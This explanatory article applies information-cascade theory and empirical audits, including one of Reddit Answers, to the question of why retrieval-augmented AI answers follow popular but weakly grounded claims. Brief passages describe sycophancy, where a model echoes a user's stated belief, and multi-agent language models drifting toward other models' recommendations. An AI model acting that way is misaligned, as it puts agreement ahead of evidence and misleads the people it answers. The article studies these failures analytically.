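# Herding in AI answers that draw on popular sources

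## What it means for an AI answer to follow the crowd

Many AI systems answer a question by fetching web pages, forum threads or company documents and having a language model write a reply from them. People have already voted on, linked to or copied much of this material, so an answer based on it can repeat the crowd's mistakes as well as its knowledge. One way this goes wrong is herding, which means following the majority claim, or the earliest one, further than the independent evidence behind it warrants. Economists have studied related behaviour in people since the early 1990s as "information cascades", and much of the vocabulary used here comes from their theory.

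In a fictional example, a user asks an AI system whether a battery tolerates fast charging. In five popular forum posts, people answer yes. All five posts derive from one early post, whose writer had fast-charged the battery for a couple of weeks and noticed no trouble. The later posters repeated the claim without testing it. There is also a test report that hardly anyone has read. Its author charged the battery at the fast rate, measured lasting damage and concluded that the answer is no. An independent origin is a source whose claim does not derive from another source in the set, so the five posts share one independent origin and the test report is another. The system has herded if it confidently answers yes when the report is in its index or in the text the model is reading.

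### How a question becomes an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) for this technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of a hundred words each and trained a retriever to find the few that best matched a question. A language model then wrote the answer from the question and those chunks. They called the Wikipedia index the system's non-parametric memory, which can conflict with its parametric memory, meaning what the language model learned in training.

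Later systems have more steps, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The system first prepares the query, often by rewriting it. A retriever then fetches candidate passages, and a reranker sorts them more carefully. The remaining passages usually go straight into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. In "agentic" versions, the model also chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes one such loop, in which the agent issues a sub-query, a search tool returns a list of pages, and a reranker picks a subset. The agent receives only that subset before deciding what to do next.

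A popularity signal is any measure of earlier attention, such as votes, links, followers or rank. It can enter at each of these steps, though it doesn't always look like a vote.

Popularity can influence a search through the model's training when the model helps prepare the query, even if the system never counts how many sources agree. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out" in which a model generates several related searches, so that a question about a weedy lawn also produces a search for the best herbicides. Some systems write a hypothetical answer and search for text that resembles it. Tang and colleagues warn that the retriever will match generated text whether or not the collection supports it. If many people in the training data said that the battery charges fast, the hypothetical answer will probably say the same, and pages that agree with it will match it better.

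Repetition can affect what a retriever selects even when the retriever doesn't use popularity. According to *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026), standard pipelines rank documents only by similarity of meaning and ignore where they come from. Five posts worded the way users word their questions can take five of the available places, while a report on "capacity loss at elevated charge rates" may match the question less well.

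Web search adds explicit signals of popularity. Google's AI features rely on its core ranking systems, and according to Google's guide to those systems, they still include PageRank, which uses the links between pages. The guide also lists systems that can counter the effect of popularity, including one that removes near-duplicates from the results and another that places original reporting ahead of pages that merely cite it. Both might well miss five people's rewordings of the same forum post.

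There is unusually direct evidence that popularity predicts which passages one AI search tool selects. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the AI search feature of the forum site Reddit, 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with others in the same threads. The strongest predictor of selection was a comment's score relative to other comments in the thread. A rise of one standard deviation in score percentile multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88. Popular comments may just be better answers. The association held up when the researchers tested how sensitive it was to unmeasured relevance, but the data are observational.

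Findings about Reddit Answers do not necessarily apply to other AI systems. Goyal and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to two older OpenAI models with web search, and only 18 of the 4,932 citations led to Reddit. The models cited institutional sites, such as those of the US tax authority and the British health service, far more often. When the models could choose whether to search, they often did not, and the crowd's views could then influence the answer only through training.

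In the last step, when the model writes the answer, the passages are side by side in the prompt and repetition becomes a signal, as does any score or rank order that the system leaves in the text. Product design can add to this. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, as a feature for surfacing information "backed up by top web results". That policy is sensible for most questions, but in the battery example it favours the forum unless the test report ranks well.

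### Choices without reasons

The economics of herding starts from the observation that other people's choices are evidence, since those people may know something. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses an example of two neighbouring restaurants to show how sensible use of that evidence can go badly wrong. A hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, one after another. General opinion very slightly favours A. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

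The next diner sees this and infers that the tip was for A. Her own tip for B cancels it, so she follows general opinion and goes to A as well. Because her choice doesn't reveal her tip, the person behind her is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after that. All hundred eat at A without anyone reasoning badly, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

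*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" for a sequence of decisions in which, from some point on, each decision-maker does the same thing regardless of their own evidence. A cascade can form even if nobody enjoys conforming or fears punishment for standing out, which distinguishes it from several older explanations of why people act alike. The paper's formal model also gives the probability that a cascade settles on the wrong choice.

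The harm arises because people see what others chose but not why. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares people who can see their predecessors' evidence with people who can see only their predecessors' actions. In the first case, the evidence keeps accumulating, and late deciders become almost certain of the truth. In the second, the public belief (what an outsider could conclude from the visible choices alone) stops improving as soon as a cascade begins.

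The pieces of this theory have fairly natural counterparts in a system that searches.

| Cascade theory | A system that searches | The battery question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier deciders | People who post, vote or link; other AI models | The early poster, those who repeated the claim, and their upvoters |
| Action | A claim, vote or link without its reasons | "Yes, it's fine to fast-charge" |
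| Private evidence | A user's document, a low-ranked page, a measurement, the model's own knowledge | The test report |
| Public belief | What the visible claims and votes suggest by themselves | A strong yes |

Other models belong in the top row because their output is now part of what models read. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that language models drifted from their independent choices when they could see other models' recommendations.

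The test report counts as private evidence, even though anyone could download it, because the popular material does not reflect it. The model's own knowledge counts for the same reason, and it can be useful. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer.

The table does not show which part of the system herds. If the reranker drops the test report, the model receives only the five posts, and a cautious yes may be quite reasonable given that input. The system as a whole has still herded, because it had better evidence in its index and didn't use it. If the report does reach the prompt and the model still answers yes, the fault lies in how the model weighed the report against the posts. These failures need different fixes, and an outsider who sees only the final answer cannot tell which one occurred.

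In Reddit Answers, at least, the earlier steps largely determine the answer. For questions from large communities, when two runs of the same question fetched identical sources, the answers were nearly identical 89.6% of the time. When the sources differed, the answers were nearly identical in one of 8,657 pairs.

### Three things that look like herding

Following a majority is often right. Suppose the five posters had each bought the battery and tested it properly, without reading one another's posts. There would then be five independent origins for yes and one for no. If the tests were of similar quality, answering yes would be justified deference, even if yes later turned out to be false. The five posts might read almost the same as in the original case, so deference and herding have to be distinguished by where the agreement came from, not by how many people agree. Perhaps the most obvious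 way for deference to become herding is correlation neglect, which means treating claims that share an origin as if each were separate evidence.

Being in a cascade is therefore not quite the same as herding. Banerjee's second diner is in a cascade but isn't herding, because she gives the person ahead of her exactly the weight that one tip deserves. A later diner who saw forty people in restaurant A and mistook them for forty separate tips would be herding.

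If there were no test report and the early poster was wrong, every available source would be wrong for the same reason, and a system that repeated the claim would not have passed over anything better. This would be a common error from a shared source, although if the system treated five copies as five confirmations and answered with great confidence, the excess confidence would still be herding. Similarly, several AI models trained on the same bad page may all give the same wrong answer, which looks like herding from outside even though no model saw another's output. One way to tell the difference is to hide the earlier answers and vote counts and ask again. If the wrong answer stays, influence did not produce it.

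Sycophancy, roughly flattery, also produces unearned agreement, but with the user rather than the crowd. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes sycophantic agreement as a model echoing the user's claim even when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user has expressed or implied some belief, preference or assumption. The battery user did neither, so a wrong yes to their question cannot be sycophancy in this sense.

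If the user had written "I've been fast-charging it for months, that's fine, isn't it?", a yes could come from the forum or from a tendency to please users that training can instil. To find out which, one would have to delete the remark and ask again. Search makes the two causes harder to separate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that retrieval systems can favour material that fits the perspective in the query, so a leading question may bring up sources that agree with it. Models can also conform for reasons that have little to do with pleasing anyone. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats a model's conformity as a function of how uncertain the model is.

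### Where the comparison with people is weak

The restaurant story depends on diners who cannot ask each other anything. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) call this the "least informative case". In their analysis, a group whose members can see each other's evidence eventually reverses its choice if enough opposing evidence arrives. A model reading forum posts is often better off than a diner. If the early post contains the words "two weeks, no problems so far", the model can see both the verdict and the weak reason for it.

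However, votes and links don't include reasons, and AI systems tend to remove the reasons that posts give. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but 0.06% of the answers it wrote from them. "I tried it for two weeks" becomes "the battery supports fast charging". Like the diner, another system that later reads this answer has the choice but not the reasons for it.

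Cascade theory also assumes that people decide one at a time, in an order they all know, which is how the second diner can work out the first one's tip. A model gets its sources in a batch, sometimes without dates, and may be unable to tell who copied whom. It does have the full text of all five posts, though, and could detect that they share an odd phrase or cite the same fortnight of charging, while a diner at the window has no comparable information. How often models use this advantage has to be measured. The theory can't predict it because it assumes that deciders reason correctly, and a language model might be swayed by repetition that would not sway a careful reader.

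Finally, the diners have only two options. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades form in large part because choices are coarse. When people can choose from a fine enough range of actions, each choice can reveal the evidence behind it, and people who decide later can keep learning. A written answer allows for such a range. The system could reply that forum users report no problems, that they all seem to rely on one person's experience, and that a test found lasting damage. If it replies only "yes", the next reader will not learn that the test exists.

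## How a cascade forms and when it goes wrong

In a better battery forum than the one above, everyone would test the battery at home before posting. The tests would be rough but give the right verdict 70% of the time. People would post one after another, each writing only "yes" or "no" after reading all the earlier posts. In the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992, this forum would still settle on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time despite all this evidence, and it would make almost no difference whether fifty people posted or fifty thousand.

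The model has two possible states, equally likely at the start. Here, the battery either tolerates fast charging or doesn't. Each decider receives a private signal (the home test) that matches the true state with probability p, which is above one half and the same for everybody. Given the true state, the signals are independent. Deciders see the earlier choices in order, but not the signals behind them. They gain nothing by agreeing with others, and each picks whichever state is more probable given what they know.

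Since all the signals are equally strong, one "yes" result cancels one "no" result, and people will sometimes be undecided. The model needs a rule for these ties, and Bikhchandani and colleagues have an undecided person flip a fair coin.

### The first three posters

Suppose that the battery does not tolerate fast charging, so the right post is "no", and that p = 0.7.

The first poster has only her own test to rely on, so she posts its result and is right 70% of the time. Everyone who reads the post can infer what her test showed.

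If the second poster's test agrees with the first post, he posts the same thing. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and he flips a coin. The first two posts are therefore both a correct "no" with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, and a wrong "yes" with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. They differ in the remaining 21% of cases.

When the first two posters disagree, the third can work out both of their test results, because the second would contradict the first only if his own test did. The two results cancel out, so she is in the same position as the first poster.

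Suppose that both posts are "yes" and the third poster's own test comes out "no". Two yeses are about three times as likely if the battery is fine as if it isn't (0.595 against 0.195), while her own result favours "no" by 7 to 3. Combining the two gives odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of "yes", a probability of 57%, so she posts "yes". She would also have posted "yes" if her test had agreed, so nobody can infer her result from her post. The fourth poster can work this out and faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after him.

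Each pair of posts either starts a cascade or, with probability p(1 − p), returns the forum to where it began. After ten posts, the chance that no cascade has started is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is the chance that a pair is wrong divided by the chance that a pair agrees:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)), which is 24.7% at p = 0.7.

The chance of a wrong cascade depends on the tie rule. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues use a version in which undecided people follow their own signal. The first two posts then always reveal the results of the first two tests, and the chance of a wrong cascade becomes (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

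| With p = 0.7 | Undecided people flip a coin | Undecided people follow their own evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two posters both right | 59.5% | 49% |
| First two posters both wrong | 19.5% | 9% |
| First two posters differ, so the process restarts | 21% | 42% |
| Third poster's confidence when she overrides her own test | 57% | 70% |
| Long-run chance of a wrong cascade | 24.7% | 15.5% |

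If a hundred people instead put their test results in a shared spreadsheet and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 64,000 tries. Three people who compared results would be wrong 21.6% of the time, slightly less often than the endless forum with coin flips. Five would be wrong 16.3% of the time, about as often as the forum without coin flips. Better tests help the forum. With p = 0.9, it is wrong 6% of the time with coin flips and 1.2% without them. But nearly all the evidence that people collect after the first few posts still goes unused.

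The order of posts also matters. If people follow their own evidence when undecided and the first four tests come out yes, yes, no, no, the forum's consensus settles permanently on "yes", whereas the same results in the opposite order would settle it on "no". A system that retrieves this consensus is therefore retrieving an answer that depends largely on who happened to post first.

Banerjee's model reaches a similar conclusion from a different setup. People choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which brings any reward. Some people have no signal, and those who have one can't tell whether it is right or random noise. Banerjee chose the tie-breaking rules to make herding as unlikely as possible, but people herd anyway. Once the first two have picked the same option on the basis of a signal, the third follows them even if her own signal points elsewhere. However large the population,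 there is a fixed chance that nobody picks the right option. If people chose without seeing each other's choices, someone in a large enough population would almost certainly find it.

Banerjee calls the cause a "herd externality". In the restaurant example, if the second diner had followed her own tip and gone to B, the third would have inferred that tip, combined it with his own and gone to B too, and so would everyone else. Her decision to go to A was sensible for her, but it kept her tip from the other diners, who ended up at the worse restaurant. Similarly, an AI answer that repeats the consensus may well serve the person who asked, but it adds one more "yes" that contains no new evidence for later readers.

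### What makes a cascade possible

The model assumes a lot, and economists have spent three decades finding out which of its assumptions matter.

Whether a cascade forms depends partly on how coarse the choices are. If posters could write any probability from 0 to 1, with a penalty equal to the squared error, they would eventually learn the truth. But Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this result is fragile. If the scale stops at 0.75, everyone who is more confident than that writes 0.75, and a cascade can start once the public belief is so high that one contrary signal can't bring it below the cap. Adding options can even make things worse, when an attractive middle option leads people to settle on it before they have used their own evidence. A continuous scale is also not enough to prevent cascades if only an exactly correct answer is rewarded, as in Banerjee's model.

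In retrieval, votes and links are coarse signals, while measured capacity losses and stated probabilities are fine-grained. A house style that turns every reasonably supported claim into "generally yes" works like the cap at 0.75, and "it depends" may well be the tempting middle option. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in their model a decider needs to see only the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections, rather than the full history. A forum that displays only a net score therefore gives its readers enough information to start a cascade.

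Another condition concerns how strong any one person's evidence can be. In the battery forum, no test favours one side by more than 7 to 3. Economists call such signals bounded, because there is a limit to how far any single one can move a person's belief. An unbounded signal has no such limit. An example is a meter that reads between 0 and 1, where a reading of 0.99 favours "yes" by 99 to 1 and 0.999 by 999 to 1. Most readings are less extreme, but the possible odds have no upper limit.

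Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, as they had in a draft (Smith and Sørensen 1996), that a crowd can settle permanently on the wrong choice if and only if private signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to go against the crowd, however long the mistake has lasted. Conformity is also more informative, because any poster might have had a reading strong enough to object, so each one who goes along provides a little evidence that the crowd is right. People may then all act alike without ever being in a cascade, since each would have acted differently given different evidence.

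The reassurance is limited because such learning can be extremely slow. For some signal distributions, the expected time until a correct herd forms is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no one could tell from data whether overwhelming evidence is very rare or doesn't exist.

For a system that searches, the equivalent is the best single page it could find and how much weight it gives that page. A home anecdote can generally provide only limited evidence, while a careful laboratory test can outweigh a great many anecdotes. But if the retriever never returns the test, or if the system counts every page equally, the system limits how much a single source can affect the answer, even when the evidence is strong enough to justify more.

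Cascade models usually assume that everyone wants the same thing. When tastes differ, Smith and Sørensen found that learning can also stop in another way, which they call confounded learning. Choices remain split between the two options forever, and no one can learn decisively from past choices which option suits them. Suppose some battery buyers want many years of use and others replace their phones every year. A lasting mix of "yes" and "no" on the forum might then reflect the mix of buyers more than anything about the battery. A system that reported "opinions are divided" would be accurate but not very useful, and it would do better to find out which kind of buyer is asking.

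### Who reads whom

In the models so far, each person sees every earlier choice. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, let each person see only some of them. They call a finite group "excessively influential" if infinitely many later people each have at least some fixed, positive chance of seeing only that group's choices. When such a group exists, the population never becomes reliably right, even if private signals are unbounded, because people who see only that group's choices have nothing else to draw on except their own evidence.

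When no such group exists and signals are unbounded, people converge on the right choice. This holds even in sparse networks, such as a chain in which each person sees only the choice immediately before theirs. Convergence depends on the trail of evidence behind choices continuing to grow, so a person who reads one recent, well-informed source can be better off than one who reads fifty that all go back to the same three sources.

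With bounded signals, learning fails in most of the usual networks, but it can succeed if each person has a small chance of choosing without seeing anyone else, and that chance shrinks towards zero slowly enough that such people keep appearing. (A chance of 1/n for the nth person would do.) Their choices keep adding fresh evidence for those who see the whole history, and eventually almost everyone chooses correctly. Banerjee's suggestion of hiding the first few choices rests on similar reasoning.

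In retrieval, the excessively influential group is a handful of old pages that top the results for every phrasing of a question. The isolated people are those who test a battery and write about it before looking up what others think. There will probably be fewer of these people if more writers begin by asking an AI system that has read the top pages.

The results on networks also assume that people know whose choices they are seeing, so they can give less weight to anyone who is overrepresented. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which people didn't know whom they had sampled, and overrepresentation of a single person was enough to prevent learning. A language model that receives five anonymous posts is closer to the second case, unless it can work out from the text that they share a source.

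Small differences in expertise can also do harm. Suppose the first poster's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second poster should now defer to her even when his own test disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The forum then relies on her judgement alone and is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% or 16% when she was no better than the rest. She would do more good by posting later, after others had revealed what they knew. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limited the senior judges' influence on the others. A search engine that puts the most reputable site first uses the opposite order, and if other writers take their answer from that site, their agreement is not further evidence for it.

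### Why a little news can end a cascade

A crowd of thousands looks hard to move. In a cascade it isn't, because only the first few people's evidence is behind it.

In the battery forum example with coin flips, the odds in favour of "yes" were about 3 to 1 when the cascade on "yes" began, and they are still 3 to 1 after ten thousand more posts. Suppose someone then publishes a "no" result from a test that is right just 57% of the time, and everyone can see it. That test is weaker than any poster's own evidence, but it is enough to make the next poster go by her own test result again. Posts then start to add information again, although the forum may still return to "yes".

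The threshold depends on the tie rule. If undecided people follow their own evidence, the cascade rests on two full test results, and the published test must be as accurate as a private one, at 70%. Under either rule, the number of people who joined after the cascade began does not affect the threshold.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public news helps a crowd reach the correct cascade when p = 0.75. Without news, the crowd reaches it 81% of the time. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, each no more accurate than a private signal, this rises to 86%. With ten per thousand, it rises to 98%.

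Once a cascade is under way, public evidence can only help, because people are no longer learning anything from each other's choices. Before the first choice, though, a weak public signal can leave some people worse off, because it may make early choices less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues worried about early medical reports on the benefits of oat bran for this reason.

They also offer a possible example of a reversal from a village in New Mexico in the 1940s. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero to 60% in two years. Two years later, the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse. The example is only suggestive, because the growers could also learn by tasting the corn themselves.

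The retrieval equivalent of public news is a new test report, correction or product recall that reaches the model along with the popular posts. In theory, one decent report should overturn a very long list of agreeing posts, but only if readers know how little evidence is behind the agreement. A reader who treated five yeses as five separate home tests would put the odds at about 69 to 1, and for ten yeses at nearly 4,800 to 1. A laboratory report that is right 95% of the time is worth 19 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the 3 to 1 that the cascade deserves but not either of those inflated figures. Correlation neglect, the mistake of treating copied answers as independent, therefore makes a fragile consensus hard to overturn. Because of it, the theory doesn't show that an AI system will change its answer when good evidence appears.

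### What people do in the laboratory

The deciders in these models reason perfectly, unlike real people. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with two urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought had been picked. They earned money for a correct guess. Each draw was therefore a private signal with p = 2/3, and the guesses were the visible choices.

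If the first two guesses match and reveal the first two draws, the third person should make the same guess even after drawing the opposite ball, since the odds still favour that guess 2 to 1. In the version with these urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible. Some of these cascades were wrong, as the theory predicts. Cascades can thus form among people who are paid to be right and have no particular reason to please each other.

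Later experiments revealed the opposite bias, with people relying too much on their own signals. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind, enough to estimate directly how often a person in a given situation would have won by going against their own signal. When following others was the better bet, people did so less than half the time. The average person abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

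The size of this bias is in doubt. Commenting on that work in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the participants had been told the true figure. Noise in the estimates could make sensible players look stubborn. To show this, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how often players who were fairly careful and understood the evidence correctly would appear to make the right choice when they should follow others. The result was 61% by the original method and 88% by the corrected method.

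Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then applied the correction to 30,683 real decisions by 2,948 people, in a collection of experiments that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's. When people should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When they should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. The typical person switched once the chance of winning by switching reached 61%, instead of 68%. People were still biased, but it cost them fairly little. They earned 87% of what they could have when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention a large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

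People in these experiments follow others somewhat too little. This slightly helps anyone who relies on crowds, because a person who stubbornly reports their own ball gives everyone else evidence that a perfectly rational follower would have withheld. A long run of agreement among such people is therefore better evidence than it would be in the model. But the experimenters gave every participant a ball, while many people who post "yes" on a real forum have never tested anything, so their stubbornness adds no evidence.

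An answer that agrees with the crowd is also not necessarily an error. With p = 0.7, a person who always trusts their own test is wrong 30% of the time, while one who joins the crowd after a cascade has started is wrong 25% or 16% of the time, depending on the tie rule. An AI system whose only contrary evidence is one more rough home test should therefore go along with the crowd. It has a case for departing from the crowd only when it has stronger evidence, such as the laboratory report, or reason to think that the crowd's many opinions trace back to one or two.

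## How popularity decides what an AI system reads

In the battery forum of the cascade models, everyone reads every earlier post before writing their own. Real sites have too many posts for that, so they sort them, often by votes or links, and people mostly read what is near the top. People therefore learn what others think from a post's popularity, which also determines whether they see the post. Both effects have already shaped the votes that an AI system finds when it searches such a site.

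### Popularity among people

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured these effects with a music website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group, the independent world, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other visitors also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these visitors to eight influence worlds, each with its own download counts, which started at zero. Each song's popularity could therefore develop separately in eight worlds, and its popularity in the independent world showed how much people liked it without seeing others' choices.

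The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, so the download counts were the only influence. The second time, the influence worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every influence world than in the independent world. Inequality was greater with the sorted column than with the grid.

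Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between all pairs of worlds. The influence worlds differed from one another more than random halves of the independent world did, and the sorted column increased the differences. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

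Anyone who saw only one of the eight worlds would find a clear ranking and could easily mistake it for a ranking by quality. A search system is always in that position, because the web has only one history. Songs are a matter of taste, though, and people may find it easier to correct a popular factual claim, at least if they can check it. (Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models as the listeners.)

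*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the true download ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered. This self-correction, or movement back towards what independent judgement would have chosen, did not protect songs of middling quality.

A single vote can change a comment's score on a real site. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor described an experiment with 101,281 comments on a social news site. They randomly gave some new comments one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone, and the final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting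 effect on scores because other users corrected them.

Because the votes were random, the quality of the comments cannot explain the difference. A high score therefore partly reflects early luck. The errors mostly inflate scores, because users corrected undeserved downvotes but added to undeserved upvotes. In the battery example, one friend's upvote in the first hour could have given the early post a lasting advantage over a better one.

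### When a search engine does the sorting

A new web page needs readers before anyone will link to it, but few readers will find it if search engines rank pages by links. *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004) models this problem. When people browse by following links, a page's visits rise roughly in proportion to its popularity. When people rely on a search engine that ranks by popularity, visits are inversely proportional to a page's position in the results raised to the power of 3/2, and position depends on popularity with the same exponent. Visits therefore rise with popularity to the power of 9/4, so a page that is ten times as popular gets nearly 180 times as many visits. In this model, a good new page takes dozens of times as long to become widely known as it would if people browsed by following links.

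Two years later, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with traffic data in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*. They estimated that if everyone searched, visits to a site would rise with its number of links to the power of about 1.8. The exponent in the data was about 0.8, so a site with ten times as many links got only about six times as many visits, which is less than even the browsing model predicts.

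Their explanation is that people search for different things. A famous page competes only for the queries it matches, so an obscure page on battery chemistry can rank first for a query that hardly any other page matches. Varied queries therefore spread traffic across the web much more evenly than one would expect from the rich-get-richer argument.

This reply is convincing for the web as a whole, but varied queries protect obscure topics more than they protect unpopular answers to common questions. If thousands of people ask whether a particular battery tolerates fast charging, the five forum posts and the test report compete for the same places every time.

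### What Reddit Answers selects

The audit of Reddit Answers by Goyal and colleagues shows both patterns in an AI system. They collected posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice on subjects such as personal finance, law and health anxiety. Ten of the communities were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were much smaller. A language model condensed each post into a short question, and the researchers kept 500 questions per community. They ran the questions through Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart, and downloaded every discussion thread that the answers listed as a source. This gave them 337,690 threads with 14.68 million comments, including the comments that the system had not used.

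Each question came from a post, so the researchers knew of one relevant source for it. Reddit Answers listed that post among its sources for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. Posts with higher scores were more likely to be listed, and the reported estimates imply that a tenfold higher score raised the odds by roughly 64% in large communities and 42% in small ones. Since each post had asked its question, differences in topic are unlikely to explain much of this, though popular posts may also be clearer or have better replies.

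Answers drew on a wide range of posts across the site. The most reused 1% of posts appeared in only about 5% of answers for the large communities and 3.5% for the small ones. Different questions led to different threads, as Fortunato and colleagues would have predicted.

Within a thread, however, the comments that Reddit Answers used were much more popular than the rest. Their median score percentile was 0.91, meaning that a typical one outscored about nine in ten comments in its thread. The median for comments it did not use was 0.45. Only 0.53% of the comments it used had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

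The odds of selection are 2.88 times as high for each rise of one standard deviation in score percentile, which would turn a 5% chance into about 13%. If scores are spread evenly over the percentiles, one standard deviation is about 29 percentile points, so the gap between the two medians corresponds to roughly five times the odds.

Selected comments also tended to be earlier, appearing a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. This advantage remained when the researchers held score constant, and also when they looked only at direct replies to the post. The commenter's reputation mattered less. Karma, Reddit's running total of the votes a user has received, had no clear overall association with selection, and seems to help mainly through the votes and position that a comment has already gained.

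Other features can make up for a low score. Among direct replies, one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of selection by 1.77, and an external link multiplied them by 1.59. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.8, nearly the same as one standard deviation of score. A long comment with a link to the battery test could therefore overcome a moderate lack of votes. Reddit Answers also selected formal comments more often and first-person accounts less often, so a comment like "I measured mine and it had lost a fifth of its capacity" would be at a disadvantage even though it is useful evidence.

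### Popularity or quality?

These figures come from comparisons within threads. Suppose that a thread has one selected comment. The model gives comment j a probability of being that comment equal to

exp(β·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β·xₖ),

where xⱼ lists the comment's features, such as score percentile, length and age, β holds the weights that the researchers estimate, and the sum runs over all the comments under comparison in the thread. Anything that these comments share, such as the topic, the community or the popularity of the thread itself, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out. A busy thread on an easy question therefore can't create a false link between score and selection.

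Differences in quality between comments can still explain why the system selects those with more votes. A clear, correct reply may collect votes for those qualities, and the system may select it for the same reason without using the votes. The data would look much the same if the system simply picked the comments with the most votes, but only then would a planted upvote change the answer.

Goyal and colleagues tried to narrow this gap in two ways. They repeated the analysis with only direct replies to the post, because replies to other commenters often say just "thanks" or "same here". The figure for score barely changed, at 2.86. They also estimated how strongly unmeasured features would have to affect selection, relative to the measured ones, to explain an association away. The estimate was six times as strongly for first-person language and 2.7 times for formality. They give no such estimate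 for score, which had the strongest association. The comparison among direct replies is therefore the main defence of that result, though direct replies still vary widely in quality.

The early advantage makes it less likely that quality alone explains which comments the system uses, since arriving five hours sooner doesn't make a comment a better answer. But people who know the answer may reply faster. A proper test would assign votes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did, and then see which comments the system used. Goyal and colleagues note that this would probably mean manipulating content in real communities. The audit shows that Reddit Answers mostly repeats what voters have already rewarded, but until someone finds an acceptable way to run such a test, it's unclear how far the system would repeat voters' mistakes.

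### Systems that search the whole web

The two older OpenAI models in the same audit hardly ever cited Reddit, which is evidence against generalising from the site. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-4o mini did so for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. When the researchers forced them to search, only seven of their 4,170 citations led to Reddit. Votes on Reddit comments could hardly have influenced these answers through search.

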